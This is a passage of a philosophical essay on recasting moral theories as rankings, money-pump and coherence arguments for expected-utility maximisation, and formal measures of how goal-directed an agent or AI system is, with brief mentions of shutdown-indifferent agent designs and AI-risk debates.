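She can also describe acts that are better but wrong, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. A single ranking that matches her verdicts has to place that act below every permissible alternative, alongside acts such as giving slightly too little to charity. The ranking still shows that the doctor acted wrongly, but not that the doctor did more good than the rules allowed.

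People can even agree on how to rank outcomes and still disagree about what someone ought to do. In an example of Frank Jackson's, wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and tolerable things if he raises neither. He is free to raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't raise the right. Some philosophers say he ought not to raise his left arm, given what would follow. Others say he ought to, because that is part of the best thing he could do. Both sides rank the outcomes the same way, so "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" can't simply be two names for one thing.

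These arguments do not threaten any claim the pragmatic project makes. Seth Lazar, for instance, consequentialises his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when people are uncertain. Schroeder questions whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is that the simplest function becomes the default, and other values are left out unless someone makes the case for including them. His example is health economics, where researchers compare treatments by the disability-adjusted life years they save. In 1996 Christopher Murray cited considerable evidence that people care about how health is distributed as well as about the total. He still left distribution out of the measure, because the evidence conflicted and the grounds for such concerns were contentious. Economists can add a term for distribution to this kind of total, but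 Schroeder says they rarely do, even when they agree that distribution matters.

### Matching verdicts and explaining them

Critics often call recast theories gimmicks. Notational and pragmatic consequentialisers can accept the charge, since neither group claims that the new version is better. Earnest consequentialisers can't, so they avoid the Footian procedure. They start with independent judgements about which outcomes people should prefer, compare these with their judgements about which acts are right, and revise both until the two sets match. In Abe's case, they argue that people bear a special responsibility for their own acts, which many of their opponents also believe.

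This method can fail to give the verdict its users wanted, which is some evidence that it isn't a gimmick. Suppose a theory requires a mother to hand her daughter over to the police, but it seems that she should prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. An earnest consequentialiser has to give up one of these judgements, while someone using the Footian procedure would rank the arrest higher. But some verdicts require rankings that are hard to believe. To match an absolute ban on lying, a person must regard her own lie today as infinitely worse than anyone else's lies or her own lies tomorrow.

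Even a believable ranking of outcomes may not explain anything. W. D. Ross argued that if breaking promises is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. Hurley's *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* (2013) describes a theory that ranks acts by how strongly duty supports them, ranks their outcomes in the same order, and then requires people to bring about the best outcome. The ranking of outcomes is an "explanatory fifth wheel", because we could remove it and keep every verdict and every reason for it.

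Hurley also shows that non-consequentialists can use the same recipe to recast consequentialist theories. They can say that people ought to do the act that the best reasons support, and treat whatever makes outcomes good as a reason for acting. Classic utilitarianism then becomes the view that the best-supported act is always the one that produces the most pleasure. If being able to recast a rival theory counted in favour of one's own, both sides could claim the advantage.

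Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that earnest consequentialisers undermine their own motive. Suppose you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. Pushing him has better effects, since one person dies instead of five, so a consequentialiser who counts the push as wrong must locate the badness in the act itself. But Muñoz thinks the idea that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong is compelling only if acting just *is* producing an outcome. Hardly anyone finds it compelling that people may *believe* whatever would have the best effects, and he suggests this is because belief aims at truth, not results. If people can also act in response to something other than results, such as a person's right not to be pushed, there is no longer any reason to insist that only outcomes matter.

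Muñoz uses the example of a villain who can make people vanish at will to answer the objection that killing and letting die always differ in some physical effect, such as the movement of a hand. In one case, five people will vanish unless he makes a sixth vanish, and he does so. In another, all six are about to vanish, he can save either the five or the sixth, and he saves the five. The effects are the same, but in the first case he kills someone who was in no danger. A consequentialiser who thinks only the first act is wrong can count whether the victim was already in danger as part of the outcome, as the recipe allows. Muñoz replies that she is then treating a fact about the past as a reason, which is what her opponents do.

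His argument depends on the claim that the idea's appeal comes entirely from this picture of action. Portmore could say that the appeal comes from the link between what people should do and what they should want, and that people can care about what they have done as well as about what happens next. That would preserve an earnest consequentialism, but its ranking would have to take into account promises, past dangers and the identity of the agent. Nobody could discover how much good, in this sense, an act produces without first settling most of the moral questions that the ranking was supposed to answer.

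## Whether avoiding sure losses forces a single scale

Recasting a moral theory as a ranking shows at most that we can describe it as maximising. Another argument aims to show that agents must maximise expected utility, whatever they care about, because otherwise they would suffer avoidable losses in some situations. If the argument works, cyclic and incomplete rankings are mistakes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to every rational agent.

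### Paying for your own apple

Suppose Clara prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. She has an apple, and a trader offers her a quince in exchange for the apple and one cent. She accepts. He then offers a pear for the quince and another cent, and finally the original apple for the pear and a third cent. She accepts both times, so she now has the apple she started with and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and after a hundred rounds she has lost three dollars.

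The story relies on several assumptions:

- Each of Clara's preferences is strong enough that she will pay a cent to act on it.
- She cares only about which fruit and how much money she has, and her preferences don't change along the way.
- She treats each offer as if it were the last.
- It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferences that would lead to irrational behaviour in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises.

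The third assumption is easy to reject. Suppose Clara knows that there will be at most three offers and that the trader will leave once she refuses one. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the apple and three cents poorer. She would rather keep the quince, so she refuses the second offer. She has paid one cent for a quince, which she prefers to the apple, so she has lost nothing by her own standards.

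The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a version that works against people who look ahead. In the form that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives it, the trader makes up to three offers, and leaves as soon as Clara accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a pear.
3. Swap the apple for a quince.

Clara would accept the third offer, because she prefers quinces to apples. The second offer is therefore a choice between a pear and a quince, and she would take the pear. That makes the first offer a choice between getting a pear and paying a cent for an apple, so she pays the cent. She could have kept the apple without paying by refusing all three offers.

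Gustafsson accepts the objection that paying is sensible, since otherwise Clara would end up with the pear, but says that the argument is against her ranking, not her decision to pay. She can't rely on herself to keep the apple because her preferences form a cycle. She could resolve in advance to refuse every offer, but she would then have to turn down a quince that she prefers to what she has. A committee member who used the two-out-of-three rule would face the same problem. The argument against cycles is therefore fairly strong, provided that the outcomes are only fruit and money.

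### The other conditions

Cycles violate only one of the conditions for expected utility. Gustafsson constructs a similar pump for people who violate independence. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way.

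Suppose she has a ticket with a two-in-three chance of entry to a coin toss for $3 million, which gives her a one-in-three chance of the money overall. A trader offers to leave her alone if she pays him a cent. If she refuses and wins entry, he will offer her a sure $1 million in place of the toss, and she will accept. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her ticket. So she pays the cent, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

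Continuity is harder to defend with money pumps, and Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for it. This matters for the single-scale claim because a committee that gives the graveyard strict priority over money could meet all the other conditions. Even if the money-pump arguments for those conditions all work, they don't count against the committee's ranking.

### Hammond's derivation

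The economist Peter Hammond reached a similar conclusion without a trader. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considered decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events that end in consequences. He imposed two requirements:

- *Consistency in subtrees:* at any later point in a tree, the agent behaves as she would if the tree started there.
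- *Consequentialism:* which consequences she may end up with depends only on which are available, and not on the structure of the tree. This is a narrower use of the word than the usual one in ethics.

The ranking comes from combining consequentialism and consistency. Suppose the committee could choose among the hall, the ruin and the flats all at once, or first decide whether to take the ruin and, if it doesn't, choose between the hall and the flats. Consequentialism requires both procedures to allow the same results. Consistency requires the later choice between the hall and the flats to be the same as if the ruin had never been an option. So if the committee may choose the hall from all three, it may also choose it from the pair. And if it may choose either plan from the pair, it can't allow one and forbid the other when the ruin is also available.

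Together, these two results imply Brown's dominance condition. Since the agent may always choose something, Brown's proof applies here too, so her choices from pairs give a complete, transitive ranking.

Decision trees with chance events yield independence in much the same way. Choosing between two prizes after a chance event offers the same lotteries as choosing between the lotteries beforehand, so both choices must have the same result. To derive expected utility, Hammond must also assume continuity.

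Critics have most reason to question the requirement of consistency in subtrees. An agent who meets it never does anything *because* she planned to, or because of what she has given up. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, notes that his approach makes conflict between earlier plans and later behaviour impossible "by construction". This helps the proof, but someone who thinks plans and past choices matter will see no reason to accept the requirement.

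In the same paper, Hammond also calls past work on rationality in decision trees, including his own, seriously limited in its relevance, because people can't list in advance all the possibilities that may later be added to their trees. Even chess is too complicated for a player to analyse completely. The better money pumps have the same practical limit, since they work only if the victim knows all the offers in advance.

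### Trading down through a gap

Incomplete rankings violate Hammond's requirements too. The new committee preferred the hall with comfortable chairs (a+) to the hall without them (a), but found the ruin (b) incomparable with both. If it starts with plan a+ and somebody proposes b instead, the committee agrees, since it does not consider b worse. If somebody then proposes a, the committee agrees for the same reason, and ends up with the hall it started with but without the comfortable chairs.

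However, the ranking doesn't force the committee to make these swaps. Clara preferred each trade she made, while the committee could have refused either swap without acting against a preference. It can also avoid the loss by never taking something worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping a+ for b, it would refuse to swap b for a.

This policy never requires the committee to act against its ranking, if the committee can look ahead and its judgements of "better" are transitive. Suppose the policy rules out *y* because *y* is worse than some rejected plan *x*, and the only other option, *z*, is worse than *y*. Then *z* is also worse than *x*, so a committee that looked ahead wouldn't have given up *x* for a choice between *y* and *z*.

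In an online exchange about such policies, Gustafsson replied that the committee has no reason to refuse a once it has b, because plan a+ is gone and a is no worse than anything still available. His argument relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. He regards options the agent has already given up as sunk costs.

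The other reply is a pump that, he argues, makes accepting a loss compulsory. Suppose the ruin remains incomparable with the hall when either plan costs a pound or two more. The committee has the plan for the hall, and a developer makes up to four offers, leaving once it accepts one:

1. Pay £1 and keep the hall.
2. Pay £2 and keep the hall.
3. Swap the hall for the ruin.
4. Pay £1 and swap the hall for the ruin.

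At the fourth offer, the committee may either accept or keep the hall. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead it to pay £1 for a ruin it could have had for nothing, and couldn't lead to anything better than the ruin. Gustafsson argues that refusing would be irrational, so the committee would accept. The second offer is then a choice between the ruin and a hall that costs £2, and the committee may choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead it to pay £2 instead of £1, and again couldn't lead to anything better. So it accepts the first offer and pays £1 for a plan it already had.

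However, the committee is protecting itself only from its own later choices. If it knows that it will refuse every offer, refusing the first one is safe. Gustafsson replies that knowing this doesn't help unless accepting a later offer would be irrational, and separability implies that it would not be irrational. By his own count, the argument for completeness uses ten assumptions and the argument against cycles uses six.

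A committee that follows the policy loses nothing by its own standards, so a critic who calls it irrational is relying on separability rather than on any loss. This seems to be a serious gap in the argument that avoiding losses requires a complete ranking.

### Vetoes and weights

Another way to avoid trading down is to give each member a veto. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on this dispute, describes two parties who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. The post notes that circular preferences are easy to argue against in this setting. In the church example, the organist would veto swapping the hall for the ruin and the archivist would veto the reverse, so the committee would stay with a+.

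Vetoes can block gains for everyone, though. Suppose one proposal would raise the organist's score by 3 and lower the archivist's by 1, and a later proposal would do the opposite. The members would veto both, although accepting both would leave each of them 2 better off. To gain from such pairs, they have to agree on a plan for both proposals and stick to it.

Suppose they do this for every decision they will ever face, and may toss coins when it helps. A plan is then unbeaten if any plan with a higher expected score for one member has a lower one for the other. Mathematically, any unbeaten plan maximises some weighted total of the two members' expected scores. This is probably the best argument that avoiding avoidable losses pushes an agent towards a single scale. But the members' values don't determine the weights, and if they plan for each problem separately, they can use different weights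 each time. They also can't foresee every decision they will face.

### What the theorems establish

In discussions of AI risk, people often cite "coherence theorems". These supposedly prove that any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Critics answer that there are no such theorems. They seem to be right about the results usually cited:

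- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with conditions on preferences, and so do later theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. None of them concerns dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses. They show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. But they restrict beliefs, not preferences.
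- The complete class theorem states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

Money-pump arguments come closer to what people want from a coherence theorem, but they rely on substantive premises, such as separability. Someone could prove a theorem that states these premises explicitly. The dispute would then be about whether the agents in question satisfy them, as it should be.

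The answer matters to some AI researchers for practical reasons. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses a proposal for agents that don't mind when probability shifts between courses of events in which they are shut down at different times. In general, such agents must leave those courses of events unranked against each other. If avoiding sure losses forced every ranking to be complete, this design would be unstable.

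### Two careers and a coin

A more recent argument for completeness involves no trades. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist earns slightly more. Two people's careers depend on a coin toss. In the "mixed" lottery, the coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the "matched" lottery, both become slightly better-paid artists if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails.

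Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is better in the matched one. The matched lottery is therefore better for each person, and so apparently better overall. Yet an outcome with two artists is incomparable with an outcome with one artist and one banker, and so is an outcome with two bankers. No possible result of the matched lottery is therefore better than any possible result of the mixed one, and a principle called Negative Dominance implies that the matched lottery can't be better. We can avoid the contradiction by denying that the two lives were incomparable.

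Tarsney and colleagues themselves say that the most natural response for people who believe in incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a good reason to do so. Suppose someone can choose either a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday, or an even gamble between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble gives $150,000 and 30 days on average, so if she values money and holidays linearly, she should prefer the first job. But she may find that job incomparable with each of the gamble's two possible results. If so, her sensible preference violates Negative Dominance.

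The theory that ranks lotteries with several utility functions gives the same answer, because the plain offer scores higher on both money and holidays. In separate work, Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of outcomes, and develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. So the argument doesn't establish completeness, but it limits which principles a defender of incomplete rankings can combine. Francis and Gustafsson themselves think it far from clear that incomplete preferences are rationally permissible.

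### The robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, which applies even to the money pump for cyclic preferences. A robot that only twitches maximises its trivial utility function perfectly, so we can infer nothing about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility, unless we limit what counts as an outcome. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

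Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but she denies that coherence is therefore irrelevant to prediction. She argues that whatever produces an agent's behaviour can be in conflict internally, even if an observer could describe the behaviour as coherent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings.

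The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, both it and the people who built it have a reason to change it. Competition from more consistent programs may also push it to change. Grace expects the changed program to resemble the original, with less conflict. If an agent sometimes gives 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes only 10, it will more likely settle on a rate of 12 than come to want one particular sequence of trades.

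This seems a good answer to anyone who infers from the trivial function that coherence has no effect on behaviour. It is weaker as a prediction about how agents will turn out. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it evidently hasn't made humans coherent. She also allows that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes in his own model that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts that optimisation would produce such agents by eliminating those open to sure losses.

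How often such losses occur matters here, though it didn't for Gustafsson, who holds that cyclic preferences are irrational even if no trader ever exploits them. If nobody ever makes the relevant series of offers, an agent loses no money through its cyclic preferences, and its competitors gain no advantage from them.

### Agents who care how things come about

Like the traveller to Paris, people often value more than where they end up. Clara might enjoy swapping. If each swap is worth two cents to her as entertainment, three swaps for three cents are a good deal. We could check this by offering her an identical apple in exchange for hers plus one cent. If she refuses, the fun of swapping doesn't explain her trades.

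An agent that values a process can still be exploited by a money pump. Suppose the committee cares whether the town has voted on a plan, and a single vote approves the hall, the ruin and the flats. If the committee ranks these approved plans in a cycle, someone can exploit it just as the trader exploited Clara. The committee's outcomes are now combinations of a building and a procedure, and the argument against cycles applies to those combinations.

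The argument becomes harder to apply when outcomes are distinguished by which options the agent rejected. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But she prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are her only options, because staying would then be cowardly. If staying at home rather than visiting Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home rather than mountaineering, these preferences contain no cycle. She might also prefer mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. That would create a cycle, but nobody could exploit it, because she can't be offered mountaineering when Rome is the only alternative to staying at home.

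Gustafsson responds with a rule much like Broome's about which differences count. He allows her to care about being a coward, but not about what the alternative was. Staying at home without cowardice can then be an option alongside mountaineering, which makes a money pump possible again. This may be right about her, but the rule depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about, and she could reject that judgement without ever losing anything by her own standards.

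If the agent ranks complete histories, no two paths through a decision tree end in the same outcome. Keeping an apple by paying a cent and keeping it by refusing three offers differ by more than the cent, so the trader can't show that Clara paid for something she could have had for free. Hammond's derivation has a similar problem. A consequence that includes the order of the choices can't appear in a tree with a different order, so his requirement that the tree's structure shouldn't matter applies to almost no cases.

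The argument gives agents who value histories and processes a reason to be consistent about features that can recur in different choices. The committee can care about votes, promises and graves, but it has good reason not to rank combinations of them in a cycle. Avoiding sure losses gives it much less reason to rank every pair of combinations, and no reason to set a price for the graveyard.

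## Measuring whether a goal explains behaviour

Two committees can cast the same ten votes, one because it wants the town to have a beautiful place to gather, and the other because it follows instructions drawn from a hat. Each maximises its trivial utility function, but on Reading D, only the first has a goal that explains its votes. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to measure this difference, partly because they want to know, before a program does any damage, whether it is pursuing a goal.

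### Goals that are shorter than the behaviour

Suppose a mouse goes through 1,000 mazes, each with a single left or right turn, and finds the cheese every time. Listing its turns takes 1,000 bits. Given a map showing where the cheese was in each maze, "it goes to the cheese" describes the same turns in a few words. The trivial utility function contains the whole list, so a rule that a utility function must be shorter than a list of the behaviour it explains would exclude it.

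But this rule has a flaw. If we ignore computing time, a program that tries every act and picks the one with the highest U is only slightly longer than U and a description of the mazes combined. So if U accounts for the behaviour, the behaviour also has a short description, namely "whatever scores highest on U".

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, proposes a more careful comparison. The length of anything is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The definition then works like this:

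1. Choose a candidate goal U and a set of expectations about the world.
2. Given those expectations, find the shortest policy that would do at least as well by U as the system does.
3. Subtract the length of U and the expectations from the length of that policy.
4. Do this for every goal and every permitted set of expectations. The system's score is the highest result.

A system scores high if it achieves some fairly simple goal so well that no simple policy could match it. The trivial function scores about zero, because it takes as long to describe as the system's own policy. A constant function scores no better, because doing nothing maximises it. A rock also scores low, because a system's score can't be much more than the length of its own policy, and the rock's policy, "stay put", is very short.

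The expectations cover every world that a program could simulate, with simpler worlds counting for more. No program can do as well as possible across all of these worlds, so nobody can write a short program that searches for the best act, and an ideal agent would have an infinite score. For real agents, the definition still has a problem because it ignores how much computation a program uses. A machine that played perfect chess by examining every possible game would be very good at pursuing a goal, but it would have a low score because its program would be short. Kosoy expects that the definition will eventually need a measure of complexity suited to limited computing power.

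Description lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes them by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a policy that covers millions of situations, but it could reverse a conclusion drawn from ten votes. No program can calculate the shortest description in every case.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) use sparsity as an easier-to-compute stand-in for simplicity. They call a reward function sparse if it assigns rewards to only a few states or moves. Their score is the probability of getting a policy by solving a randomly chosen sparse reward function, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing acts at random. They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four possible acts, and trained a program to distinguish policies produced by solving a reward function from random ones.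 The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which solved policies did less often. But the program could not reliably distinguish policies that solved sparse functions from those that solved dense ones. In this setting, then, the method detected that a policy did well on some reward function, but not that the function was simple.

### Goals and mistakes

People and animals pursue their goals imperfectly, which makes it harder to identify those goals. If the treasurer panics and sells the church, she may have wanted to keep it and made a mistake, or she may have wanted above all to get rid of the loan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation does not settle such questions.

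A short argument shows why. An explanation of this kind has two parts, a goal and a method that turns the goal into behaviour, mistakes included. Together they must be enough to reproduce everything the treasurer does, so they can't be more than a few symbols shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. But some useless explanations are only a few symbols *longer* than that description:

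- Her goal is to do exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly.
- Her goal is to depart from what she does, and she fails as badly as possible.
- She has no goal, and her method is to behave as she does.

Simplicity can therefore favour the true explanation by a few symbols at most. It counts against that explanation if describing her goal and her tendency to panic separately takes longer than describing the behaviour they produce.

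Kosoy's measure excludes these explanations by considering only how well a system performs according to U, and by requiring U to be much shorter than any policy that performs as well. But Kosoy presumes that we could infer a goal more or less perfectly only from a policy with a very high score, and the treasurer is unlikely to have one. Whether a policy reveals its goal is unsettled even for ideal agents. Kosoy conjectured that if the same ideal policy maximises two goals, they must be equivalent in a certain sense, but later marked the conjecture as false in its original form.

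We can separate goals from mistakes only if we assume something about what mistakes are like. For example, we could assume that mistakes are random, and that the more a mistake sets back the goal, the rarer it is.

### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing.

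For each level of success at U that a policy can reach, the researcher finds the most random policy that reaches it. These policies range from the most competent at pursuing U to the least. The score is how much better the best-fitting policy predicts the system's behaviour than uniformly random choice does.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, then goes left or right. The imagined pursuers of the cheese differ only in how often they go to it. We score a prediction by taking the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, averaged over many trials. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one-half, so its average score is −1.

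If the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting pursuer does too. Its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47, which is 0.53 better than guessing. A pursuer that always went to the cheese would fit much worse, because it gives zero probability to something the mouse does 10 per cent of the time.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
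|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| Never | 1 |

The 80 per cent example is from MacDermott and colleagues, who give its score as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.69.

The bottom half of the table may look odd because a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. The scores match because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance. That would rule out the second useless explanation of the treasurer's behaviour, but it would also make a mouse that wanted the cheese and was consistently wrong about its location look as though it wanted to avoid the cheese.

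A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, such as maximising the number of integers. All policies achieve such a goal equally well, so a system imagined to pursue it would choose at random. Multiplying U by a non-zero constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged, as it should if the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions (a mouse that makes ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits), so scores from problems of different sizes are hard to compare.

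### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, where it gets a reward of 10. It loses 10 on the cliff that runs along the top row and 1 on any other square. With a probability of 0.3, wind pushes it one square above where its move would have taken it.

In one experiment, policies chose a random move in a fixed share of steps and otherwise made the best one. The researchers calculated each policy's score for the actual reward. They also trained a small neural network to find whichever function of the agent's position gave the highest score. In the paper's units:

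| Share of random moves | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as the researchers expected. But at 10 per cent randomness, the reward that the policy was built to pursue scores less than a tenth as much as another function. This is probably because the imagined pursuers seldom make serious mistakes, while this policy slipped as often at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a false assumption about mistakes can make the wrong goal look like the better explanation.

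The other experiment used optimal policies but made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four. The actual reward scored 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. When many policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the goal. The best function found by a search scored between 32.1 and 35.4 in all four cases, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident. The search can miss the best function, so its scores are only lower limits. With one goal square, the function it found scored 34.3, which is less than the actual reward scored.

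These tests are small, and to calculate the score, researchers must be able to run other policies in the same environment as well as observe the system.

### What the trivial function scores

Suppose a mouse always turns left and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse finds the cheese half the time, so its score for getting cheese is 0. But it scores 1 bit, the maximum, for the function that assigns 1 to turning left and 0 to turning right. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the trivial function built from that rule. With ten yes-or-no votes, each of the 1,024 ways a committee could vote scores 10 bits for the trivial function built from it, including the list drawn from a hat.

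A measure that searched all possible functions would therefore rate every such system as perfectly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose which variables U may depend on, so that she can leave out the system's own acts. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little, since the text consists of its acts. They also mention the option of penalising complicated functions, as Kosoy does.

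Leaving the mouse's acts out of U is not always enough. If U may depend on both where the cheese was and whether the mouse got it, the mouse that always turns left has a perfect score again, because those two facts together show which way it turned. It gets cheese on the left and misses cheese on the right, so we can assign 1 to those two combinations and 0 to the others. The researcher has to limit the candidate goals more tightly and defend the limit, as economists do when they test shoppers.

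### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They vary the mouse's situation in three ways. First, they remove the cheese from the grid, so wandering at random is no worse a way of getting cheese than any other. Second, they replace the mouse with a stone. Third, they replace the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

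These cases count against the loose idea that a system pursues a goal if its behaviour is optimal for that goal. They are a weaker objection to the formal measure, which gives zero in all three as long as every available policy does equally well by U. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this. They object that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed, and that the black hole's score depends on how we set up the model. The first objection doesn't seem to undermine the measure, because a zero for all behaviour means only that the situation provides no evidence. The second is right if, say, U also depends on how soon the mouse falls in, but that is a different goal.

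The measure does have a limitation. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the grid without cheese has a goal in the ordinary sense, yet scores zero for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The obvious remedy is to test the mouse in a grid that contains cheese.

Deciding how specifically to describe the goal is a more serious problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues strengthens their case. If a system's actions affect a final result only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the result. A mouse that cares only about eating will therefore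 appear at least as intent on reaching the right square as on eating.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. What each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes the measure impractical in many real settings, but a quantity can be well defined even if it would take too long to calculate.

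They are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train another program to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. That program did no better than chance. This shows that goals can be hard to read from raw weights. However, networks with very different weights can behave identically, and a method that took account of this might do better.

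Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a model fits a system, and not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues could agree with much of this, since they follow Dennett in tying goals to prediction and warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. But two researchers who agree on the variables will calculate the same score even if they disagree about whether mice want anything. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions. They also discuss a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to first estimate what a system can do, and then compare its behaviour with the best it could have done. They think this might deal with the cases of the stone and the black hole.

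### Changing the circumstances

Some of these difficulties arise because the measure covers only the circumstances a system actually meets. According to Xu and Rivera, Zachary Kenton and colleagues count an AI as agentic when it would act differently if its actions had different consequences.

Suppose two mice can smell which room the cheese is in, and both always turn towards the smell. Each finds the cheese every time and scores 1 bit. The experimenter then crosses the passages, so that each turn leads to the opposite room. After some time to explore, the first mouse learns to turn away from the smell and gets the cheese again. The second keeps turning towards the smell and misses every time. The goal of getting the cheese explains the first mouse's behaviour in both mazes, whereas the second mouse was only following a habit that led to the cheese in the original maze.

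The original measure cannot distinguish the mice even in the altered maze, because a mouse that always misses the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always reaches it. The version that makes worse-than-chance scores negative gives −1 to the mouse that always misses and 1 to the mouse that always reaches it.

A trivial function built from the mice's turns in the first maze assigns no scores to turns in the second. But someone who thinks the first mouse wants cheese can predict, before the experimenter moves the walls, what it will do afterwards.

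Further changes can tell more detailed goals apart. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If we replace the cheese with yellow wax that smells the same, a mouse that keeps going to the wax after tasting it was probably not looking for food. No series of experiments can tell every pair of possible goals apart, but a researcher usually needs to distinguish only a few.

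Failing the test is evidence against a goal only if the system could have found out about the change. A mouse that never had a chance to explore the altered maze would turn the wrong way however much it wanted the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method gives a yes-or-no answer when a degree would be more suitable. They also object that it depends on labelling some parts of the model as "mechanisms" without defining the term, so the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on the labels. They suggest calculating their own score under changed conditions, but leave this to future work.

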